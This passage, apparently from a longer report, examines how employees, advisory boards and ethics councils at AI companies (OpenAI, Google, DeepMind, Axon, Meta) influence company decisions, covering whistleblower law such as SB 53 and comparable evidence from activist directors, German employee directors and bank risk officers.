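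"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was much larger. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a third (394) worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". By mid-September OpenAI had slowed Astra, and Amodei had called for an industry slowdown with Altman's support. The letter may have made these steps easier by showing executives that many of their staff would accept delay, but the Hugging Face break-in was the more direct cause of OpenAI's slowdown. The letter was addressed to the government, which gave the signatories much less because President Trump opposed slowing down.

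None of these letters worked as quickly as the one that brought Altman back in November 2023, when staff could credibly threaten to quit in numbers that would have destroyed the company. Safety-minded staff have never made a comparable threat. Many of them think less careful people would take over their work if they left, and a rival that hired them all would probably be competing to build the same technology.

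### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report safety concerns at companies that build the most advanced AI models, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

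Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule matters most in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the company gives a reason unrelated to safety and the employee calls it a pretext.

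SB 53's protection has large gaps. The law would probably not have covered Coxon, both because he trained models and because he addressed the public. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had safety jobs, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for concerns they had raised with managers. The law also omits the right to go public as a last resort, which the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted.

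Older laws fill some of the gaps. Companies may not stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that the company's agreements did so. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, federal law has also protected its staff from retaliation for reporting that it is defrauding investors. That could cover an employee who found that Anthropic had lied to shareholders about its safeguards, but it would not cover one who merely thought the safeguards were too weak.

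### Leaving or staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made his remark about the missing plan for superintelligence in a reply to Coxon's posts. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but he did not resign. Stanciuc thought the two men had drawn opposite conclusions from the same reasoning about competition. Hubinger's statement shows that some senior staff at Anthropic can speak bluntly and keep their jobs. It also did the company little harm, since he praised its efforts and did not ask it to change anything.

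For Coxon, leaving was probably the more effective choice. As a new pretraining researcher, he had little say over safety, and his work made models more capable. Korbak could have done more by staying, because he connected outside investigators to OpenAI's records, and his successor will have to rebuild the investigators' trust. Robinson's case is less clear. He could have gone on improving launch reports, but his main complaint was the pace of launches, and he had no authority over that.

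Staying achieves little if executives don't listen. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cited The New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so the replay makes the monitors look better than they are. But the two employees had identified the right weakness, and acting on their warning might have prevented the company's worst failure. If they had resigned publicly that spring, they might have forced OpenAI to act, or only got a day of news coverage about a danger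 that had not yet harmed anyone.

Departures also change who is left to object. Suppose eight people on a safety team of 20 would oppose a risky launch. Six of them leave, along with two colleagues who would not have objected, and the company hires eight replacements, two of whom would object. The team still has 20 members, but the number of objectors has fallen to four without anyone losing an argument. The company can truthfully say that it has not cut its safety staff.

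Something like this may have happened at OpenAI after 2023. A former senior employee told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that at one point Aleksander Mądry, whom the company later reassigned, was the only person in a safety role there with any real power. But the 394 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that worried people remained at OpenAI after the departures. Employees who were not worried when they joined can also become objectors when they see new evidence of danger.

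## Advisory councils and ethics boards

Members of an advisory council can object without risking their livelihoods, but unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they cannot halt a release. Their record is therefore evidence of how much expertise and persuasion can achieve without formal power.

### Councils that Google and DeepMind closed

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss difficult questions about its AI principles, such as how to handle facial recognition. Google chose all eight members. The council planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023).

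Two appointments were controversial. Kay Coles James led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had opposed legal protections for transgender people, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, and Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April and said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions. The council had never met, so it could not have changed any product. It also gave Google little cover, since it brought nine days of bad publicity.

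DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google in 2014. Neither company published a list of members. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting at SpaceX after which Musk concluded that the board was worthless. DeepMind's founders later negotiated for more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Because the original board published nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its members objected to anything Google did.

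DeepMind's health panel was much more open. In 2016 DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with kidney damage. People were alarmed to learn that a London hospital trust had given DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records. DeepMind appointed nine unpaid reviewers, including a former member of parliament and the editor of The Lancet, gave them a budget to commission their own audits, and let them publish what they found. In their second report, in 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with its parent company, and warned that DeepMind could gain too much power over health data.

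That November, Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team. The panel closed because it had been designed for a British company working with the National Health Service, and Google thought it was unlikely to suit a global business. The reviewers had good access and could speak freely, but they had no say over the reorganisation that ended their role.

DeepMind later relied on an internal review committee. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, though their source is DeepMind. Members of an internal committee can learn what the company is doing more easily than outsiders can, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

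### Resigning from Axon's board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The company's directors appointed the first members. The board held two official meetings a year, with other contact in between, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended.

In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell it. This is one of the best examples of advisers influencing a company, since police forces were potential customers. But Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, also doubted that the technology was accurate enough, so the company gave up a product that might not have worked well.

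The board had less success with drones. In spring 2022 most of its members voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Smith announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Axon had not consulted the board about using them there. By Schuett and colleagues' count, nine of the eleven members resigned. One was Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

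Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The members' threat to resign probably contributed, but the plan had also caused a public outcry. The resignations removed the people most willing to oppose Axon's next product. Later in 2022 the company set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products with a focus on racial equity.

The earlier decision on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had started testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon could argue that the technology had improved since 2019. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate.

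### Red lines in Brussels

Advisers to governments can have similar difficulties. In an April 2019 newspaper article, Thomas Metzinger, one of the four ethicists in the European Commission's 52-member expert group, described how the group's AI guidelines lost their "red lines".

Metzinger had worked on the red lines with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando. After months of discussion, their candidates included autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chair, a former president of Nokia, then asked whether they could take out the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published guidelines called these uses "critical concerns".

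The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, shared his disappointment and agreed that industry was using ethical debates to buy time. Both men were on the losing side, so neither is a neutral witness. Bergmann's part in the work also shows that the group was not simply split between ethicists and companies. But the four ethicists in the group of 52 could not win a dispute about wording without support from many of the other members.

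Metzinger thought only the next European Commission could realistically set convincing red lines, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. When the new Commission published its plans for AI in 2020, he and another member of the group asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the group's ethicists had only been a fig leaf. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, did ban several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, but it does not cover military systems. The advisers may have helped spread these ideas, but legislators made them binding, and many campaigners had asked for the same bans.

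### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, less than two months after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company over ChatGPT's role in his death. OpenAI chose the eight members, who were specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that none of them was an expert in suicide prevention.

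The council's job was to advise OpenAI, ask questions and help define healthy ways of using AI. In OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It had already consulted some of the members about parental controls, and said they had helped it decide which controls to build first and made its messages to the parents of distressed teenagers more caring. If that account is accurate, the advisers improved a product in a way nobody at OpenAI had reason to resist.

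A harder test came within hours, when Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would let verified adults have erotic conversations, a feature that became known as "adult mode". He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. When critics objected, Altman compared the policy to age limits for films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported.

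OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to get access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

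The warning about children was well founded. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team, also opposed adult mode. She had reportedly told colleagues that it could harm users and that the company was not good enough at blocking material involving child sexual abuse. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to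 do with any issue she had raised.

No public evidence settles which account is right. Either way, Beiermeister's dismissal could discourage others from objecting, as could OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety researchers. She ran the team that wrote rules for OpenAI's products, so she was much closer to the decision than anyone on the council. But the opposition did not depend on her, because it grew after she left.

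### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, but told The Wall Street Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", Futurism reported. On 26 March the company put the plan on hold indefinitely. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to carry out long-term research into sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

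By then OpenAI had several other reasons to stop:

- Engineers had trouble training the models to write erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality.
- Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission.
- Some investors saw a risk to its reputation for what one report called a "relatively small upside".
- At least eight lawsuits claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.
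- OpenAI was cutting back on side projects, and closed its video app, Sora, the same week.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the investors' objection as possibly decisive. The order of events supports giving the council only part of the credit. OpenAI knew in January that all eight members opposed adult mode but kept working on it for about two more months, and nothing suggests that their opposition alone would have made it stop.

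The council may still have influenced how others saw the problem, perhaps more after somebody leaked its advice than in the meeting itself. OpenAI said it was waiting because it was uncertain about emotional attachment, one of the council's two main objections. The members' warnings also reached the press in March, between the second postponement and the indefinite one, and investors and lawyers would have found the phrase "sexy suicide coach" hard to ignore.

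The delay has lasted at least several months. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that OpenAI had set no launch date, though the company has not ruled the feature out.

The council has shrunk. By June 2026 OpenAI's website listed six members, with no reason given for the change. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Sara Johansen of Stanford were no longer listed, though both were on the original list in Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. If she is the same person, she has moved from advising on such policies to running them, which should give her more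 influence but makes her less independent.

### Binding decisions at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board is the main exception to the rule that ethics boards only advise. It hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has to follow its decision on whether a post stays up. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the board's first four leaders in 2020, and they helped it choose the other members. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

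The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook had suspended after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but objected that it was indefinite, which Facebook's rules did not allow, and gave the company six months to reconsider. In response, Facebook set a two-year limit of its own choosing, and it restored the accounts in early 2023. The company also refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions in the case.

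In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is impressive given that Meta doesn't have to follow the board's policy advice, but the percentage is a poor measure of the board's influence.

The implementation rate for the Oversight Board's recommendations gives each one the same weight, so clarifying one sentence in a rule counts as much as changing how Meta treats millions of posts. The rate also doesn't account for what Meta would have done anyway. Suppose the board makes 300 recommendations and Meta implements 225, but had already planned 135 of those. The board then made a difference in 90 cases, or 30% of its recommendations. The board's reports have included a category for measures that Meta says it has taken, or was already taking, without publishing proof. Even when Meta changes a rule, the board needs Meta's data to find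 out whether users are better off.

The implementation rate also excludes decisions the board had no chance to advise on. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no assessment of their effect on human rights. These were among the most important changes to Meta's policies in years, but they did not lower the implementation rate.

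### How to design an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues examined how an AI company could set up an ethics board that reduces serious risks. Six of the choices they discussed bear directly on whether a board can influence a company that disagrees with it:

- **Legal form.** A separate organisation with a contract is harder to control than a committee inside the company, and a court can enforce the contract. But outsiders may take longer to learn how the company works.
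- **Members.** A board is more independent if it chooses its own new members and if the company cannot remove them for their opinions. Famous members add what the paper calls "glamor", which the company can use in its publicity.
- **Funding.** A company that pays the board directly can threaten to stop. Paying several years in advance through a trust reduces this risk.
- **Binding power.** Binding decisions are more effective, but companies are reluctant to give up control. Even a contract cannot force a company to obey, since the worst legal consequence is having to pay for breaking it.
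- **Access.** Managers may withhold information or bury it in long documents, so members need other sources, such as employees they trust.
- **Publication.** A board without legal power can still put pressure on a company by publishing its advice, and members can threaten to resign.

The table shows scores for two of the boards on these choices. A board gets two points for each choice that makes it largely independent of the company, one for each that makes it partly independent, and none where the company keeps control.

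| Design choice | Meta's Oversight Board | Axon's ethics board, 2018–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 2: a separate company owned by a trust | 0: an advisory group that Axon could close |
| Members | 1: Meta chose the first leaders, but the board helps to select later members | 0: Axon's directors appointed the first members |
| Funding | 1: Meta is the only funder, but pays the trust years in advance | 0: Axon paid the members directly |
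| Binding power | 1: binding on individual posts but not on policy | 0: advice only |
| Access | 1: can question Meta, which may refuse to answer | 1: regular contact, but no consultation on drones in schools |
| Publication | 2: publishes its decisions and reasons | 1: published two annual reports |
| **Total out of 12** | **8** | **2** |

Axon's board scored only 2, but it helped keep facial recognition off the company's cameras for about six years. Meta's board scored 8 and could not stop the company from rewriting its rules on hateful speech. The score measures how hard it is for a company to ignore or get rid of its board, not how important the questions the board may decide are. Meta made its board's decisions binding only on individual posts.

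A strong board could also make a company less careful. Schuett and colleagues warned that other teams might check risks less thoroughly if they expected the board to do it, which would be dangerous if the board's part-time members could only look over the results. The researchers recommended treating an ethics board as an extra layer of defence, not a replacement for the company's own checks.

OpenAI's well-being council would score about as low as Axon's board did. OpenAI selected its members and can ignore their advice, which the council does not publish. Publication would be the easiest of these to change. If OpenAI had been required to publish the council's advice on major products and its own response, as Meta does with its board's recommendations, the public would have learned in January that all eight members opposed adult mode. OpenAI would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

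## Evidence from activist directors, employee directors and risk officers

There are too few AI companies for researchers to make statistical comparisons, but other industries have enough. The most useful studies are about directors who join boards through investors' campaigns, directors elected by employees, and risk officers at banks.

### Directors with investors behind them

An activist director joins a board through an investor's campaign to change the company. The investor, usually a hedge fund with a minority of the shares, either settles with the company or runs its own candidates against the board's in a proxy fight. *The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study by Ian Gow, Sa-Pyung Sean Shin and Suraj Srinivasan of 3,259 campaigns at US companies from 2004 to 2016. The campaigns put 1,623 activist directors on boards.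 The researchers compared the companies that gained activist directors with companies where activists had campaigned without winning a seat, and with companies that had faced no campaign.

Companies with activist directors sold more of their businesses, made fewer acquisitions and replaced their chief executives more often. They borrowed more, paid more to shareholders, and spent less on equipment and on research and development. Payouts increased most where the director worked for the hedge fund, by nearly 15% of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Return on assets, which measures profit against everything the company owns, rose by 1.8 percentage points over five years.

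Activist directors rarely hold a majority, so they have to persuade their colleagues. Those colleagues have reason to listen, because a director who resists a popular campaign may lose their seat. Gow, Shin and Srinivasan (2016), in *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism*, found that directors were almost twice as likely to leave the board if activists had targeted their company.

The main weakness of this research is that hedge funds choose their targets. They tend to seek seats at companies with poor share performance and low dividends, which might have changed course anyway. A fund may also win a seat because the company is already close to accepting its demands. But funds with a director on the board were more likely to win certain demands, such as a blocked merger, the sale of a division or a higher payout. This suggests but doesn't prove that the seat itself helped.

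The shareholders' gains may come with harm to other people. According to the Strategic Management Society, Brian Connelly and three colleagues found that activist directors tended to make managers more short-sighted and that reports of harm to other stakeholders increased. Gow and his colleagues doubted that activists were short-sighted, because funds with their own employee on the board kept their shares for a median of 3.2 years. Although that is a long time for an investor, someone trying to prevent a disaster may need to think a decade ahead.

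### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In December 2020 a new investment firm, Engine No. 1, began a campaign to change the board of the oil company ExxonMobil. The firm owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares, RTTNews reported. Exxon's market value had halved since 2010 and its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021).

Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon's board lacked energy experience and had no credible plan for making money as the world cut its emissions, and it nominated four candidates. Exxon began making concessions before the vote. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had added three directors of its own choosing that year and had acknowledged that it was responding to shareholder pressure. Exxon had also created a business called Low Carbon Solutions, with $3 billion to invest through 2025.

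In May 2021 shareholders elected three of Engine No. 1's four candidates to ExxonMobil's 12-member board. According to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board*, Kaisa Hietala had run the renewable fuels business of the Finnish refiner Neste, Gregory Goff had led a US refiner, and Alexander Karsner was a strategist at Google's parent company. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) explained that large investors such as BlackRock and State Street decided the result. BlackRock alone held 6.7% of Exxon, more than 300 times Engine No. 1's stake.

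In January 2022 Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the much larger emissions from customers who burn its fuel. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned about climate change, gave the new directors some of the credit. He told Sustainable Investor that Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for reducing emissions, and had not let its largest investors meet the board.

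Exxon also increased its investment in oil and gas. In 2024 it completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large US oil producer, for about $60 billion. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) concluded that Exxon had increased its commitment to fossil fuels. In December 2026 Exxon said it would raise production by about 10% in 2027, to the equivalent of 5 million barrels of oil a day, according to EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026).

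Exxon's planned low-carbon spending rose after the 2021 vote and was later cut. The plan it announced before the vote came to roughly $600 million a year. It later planned to invest up to $30 billion in lower-emission projects from 2025 to 2030, but in December 2025 it cut that to about $20 billion, or about $3.3 billion a year. The earlier and current plans don't cover exactly the same projects, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. NLPC, an advocacy group that thinks Exxon is still spending too much on climate, said most of the $20 billion would go to carbon capture, hydrogen and biofuels. Exxon's total capital budget for 2027 is $28 billion to $30 billion, according to CFi.CN's *埃克森美孚2027增长战略 产量500万桶200亿回购* (2026), so the lower-emission projects would take about a ninth of it.

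The new directors can claim only partial responsibility for the increase, because in 2022 Congress raised the tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide, which gave any oil company a reason to invest. Outsiders also can't tell whether the three directors opposed the later cut, because boards don't publish how their members vote.

Exxon's relations with climate-minded investors got worse. In January 2024 it sued two of them over a shareholder proposal for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, and a judge dismissed the case after one of them promised not to submit it again. Exxon has since let individual shareholders leave a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, according to ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). Individuals own about 38% of the shares, but only about a quarter of them usually vote. They can cancel or override the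 instruction, but Exxon doesn't offer one for voting against the board. A proposal to add such options won 23.5% of the vote in May 2026, according to ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026).

At the same meeting, shareholders re-elected Hietala and Karsner along with the rest of the board's nominees, who won 97.7% of the vote on average. Goff was no longer a candidate. Most shareholders had little to complain about, since Exxon's shares had returned 29% a year over the five years to December 2025, enough to turn $100 into about $357. The new directors deserve only part of the credit for those returns too, because the share price was very low at the start of the period and oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

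### Why profit is an easier cause to win

The three directors needed four more votes for a majority on the 12-member board. A director who wants to sell a failing division can show the others a forecast of higher profits, and large shareholders will probably agree. But leaving profitable oil in the ground would reduce the value of shares owned by the people who elect the board. Even directors who worry about the climate may think they have no right to do that, or expect to lose their seats if they try.

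Engine No. 1 made a financial argument. In 2020 oil looked like a bad investment, so people who wanted higher returns and people who wanted lower emissions could vote for the same candidates. When oil became very profitable again, the two groups wanted different things. The directors kept their seats, but the argument that had won over BlackRock no longer held.

Financial goals are also easier to check. Any shareholder can see from the accounts whether a company has paid a higher dividend, and an activist can start another campaign if it hasn't. A board that promises to take the climate more seriously can keep that promise in many ways, some of which take little effort.

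A safety-minded director at an AI company may likewise lose colleagues' support for a measure once the commercial reason for it disappears.

### Employee seats on German boards

Employee directors have a more secure position than most safety-minded insiders because the law reserves seats for them. In Germany, a company's supervisory board appoints and oversees its executives. Until 1994, every stock corporation except some family firms had to give employee representatives at least a third of the seats on this board. A reform that August exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their employee directors.

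In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) used the reform to find out what employee directors change. A company's date of incorporation determined whether it had to have them. A company founded in early 1994 and one founded in early 1995 faced much the same economy, but only the older one had to have employee directors. If companies could choose, a comparison would be misleading, since the companies that chose employee directors might already treat their workers better.

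Older companies might still differ from younger ones simply because of their age, so the researchers also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules did not change in 1994. Suppose that stock corporations founded just before the reform pay an average of €40,000 and those founded just after it pay €39,000. The estimated effect of employee directors is €1,000 if older and younger limited liability companies pay the same, but zero if the older ones also pay €1,000 more, because age then probably explains the gap.

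The researchers found no effect on wages, even in companies with a lot of freedom to set them. NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a later overview of the research, called this a "relatively moderate picture" of employee representation. The result is striking because employees obviously want higher wages, and employee directors could see the company's plans and speak at every meeting. But they had only a third of the votes, and higher wages would have reduced the owners' profits.

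Employee directors may have had more influence on decisions where the owners had less to lose. An earlier draft of *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) reported that companies with employee directors invested more and outsourced less. The later version has a weaker finding, that employee directors increase investment if they affect it at all. This still contradicts the fear that they drive investment away.

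This is the best evidence of cause and effect in these studies, but it covers a narrow case. Most of the companies were fairly small, and employees had other ways to press their demands. As the researchers explained in a summary for the Cato Institute, German unions negotiate minimum wages for whole sectors, and works councils represent staff inside each company. An employee director might add little in Germany but more in a country without these institutions. The reform may also have changed which founders chose to set up stock corporations, although comparing companies founded close to the cutoff reduces that problem.

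The study shows that information, a secure seat and a third of the votes may not be enough for employees to win something that costs the owners money. We can't infer from it what would happen if employees had half the seats or a veto.

### Risk officers at US banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like that of a head of safety at an AI company. Traders and executives earn bonuses for profitable bets, some of which produce steady gains for years and then an enormous loss. The risk officer is supposed to notice and stop such bets.

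Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks were safer when risk officers had more standing. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they collected six facts from the company's public filings:

- whether it had an officer responsible for risk across the whole company
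- whether that officer was a senior executive
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid people there
- how the officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

The researchers combined the six facts into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the facts so that the score captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

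The pay measures are a clever way to detect a risk officer who has the title but little power. The share of banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, when having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. But even in 2009, the risk officer was among the five highest-paid people at only 43.5% of the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% over the whole period. After they adjusted for size, profitability and other differences, banks with higher scores in one year had lower tail risk in the next. The same was true when they compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences between banks can't explain the result.

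The researchers then compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its performance in the financial crisis. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 11% lower tail risk. The researchers warned against relying on the exact size of these effects. Banks with higher scores also seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the largest banks holding disproportionately many.

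A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more authority, in which case the officer need not have caused the lower risk. Evidence from the Russian financial crisis of 1998 supports this explanation. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk management in the following years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. They seem to have had a lasting appetite for risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not account for the whole relationship, but they accepted that the two explanations were very difficult to separate.

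Another study found that risk officers could make banks less careful. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined why banks bought so many new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) after appointing chief risk officers. The sample was the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

They gave two reasons. The first was that many risk officers had stopped trying to minimise risk and instead aimed for the highest profit at a permitted level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Kim Pernell told the American Sociological Association that these officers had "rebranded themselves" and reduced the financial cushions that protected the banks. The second was that other managers became less careful. According to a University of Toronto article, the new post led them to think somebody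 else was taking care of risk, so they had less reason to police their own decisions.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pernell and her colleagues examined what happened when a bank appointed a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much authority the officer and the board's risk committee had. A risk officer with little authority could easily make colleagues less careful without being able to stop them from taking risks. The studies also measured different outcomes. Ellul and Yerramilli found no clear link in 2007 and 2008 between a bank's score and how many derivatives it held for trading, so powerful risk officers may have limited the worst losses without reducing the number of derivatives.

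### Plans that companies announced and never carried out

Banks can appoint risk officers mainly to satisfy their supervisors. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means adopting a formal structure or policy while leaving daily practice unchanged. An insider could give a company cover in this way without influencing anything, so it matters how common decoupling is and whether outsiders notice.

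*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined whether companies carried out the executive pay plans they announced. In the 1980s, many investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on performance. Companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which reward executives only if they reach certain goals over several years. The study covered more than 400 large US companies over ten years and found 197 such plans. Companies carried out 95 of them and announced the other 102 without ever putting them into practice.

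The stock market rewarded both groups. The table shows how much better their shares did than expected.

| Period around the announcement | Plans carried out | Plans not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | +1.85% | +2.13% |
| More than a year | +1.59% | +1.96% |

The two-day gains don't show that investors were naive, because if about half of all plans are genuine and nobody can tell which, it is reasonable to pay a little more for shares in every company that announces one. But the companies that had not carried out their plans still had the gain more than a year later, when investors could have found out. Among these companies, the two-day gain was also larger for those that had said the plan would align executives' interests with shareholders' (2.83%, compared with 1.37% for the rest).

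Empty plans also protected chief executives from stronger reforms. Investors often wanted somebody other than the chief executive to chair the board. In a given year, the odds of a company making this change were 56% lower if it had recently announced a plan and not carried it out than if it had no plan. Genuine plans reduced the odds by 66%, perhaps because investors thought a company with good incentives needed less supervision. So investors' pressure for reform fell whether or not the company carried out its plan.

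The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to announce a plan. Chief executives with firm control of their boards might have announced empty plans and also remained chair of the board. The researchers adjusted for several measures of the board's power but could not measure everything. The study is also about pay, and investors in the 1980s had much less information than they do now.

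Later research on share buybacks suggests when decoupling is likely. When a company announces that it may buy back its own shares, their price usually rises, but the company doesn't have to buy any. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found that companies were more likely to announce buybacks and not follow through when their top executives had power over the board. In a study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes, reported by the University of Illinois News Bureau, companies in financial trouble were less likely to carry out the buybacks they had announced.

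Disclosure seems to help. From January 2004, US companies had to report each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, followed 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies completed more of what they had announced than companies did before the rule. The study only compares two periods, though, and companies may have had more cash to spend in the second.

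### What carries over to AI companies

Activist directors, employee directors and risk officers differ from safety-minded insiders at AI companies in where their power comes from, how easy their goals are to measure, and who suffers if they fail.

| Insider | Source of power | Is the goal easy to measure? | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist director | Shareholders, who can replace the board | Yes, payouts and profits are in the accounts | Shareholders |
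| German employee director | A law that reserves a minority of seats | Yes, for wages | Employees |
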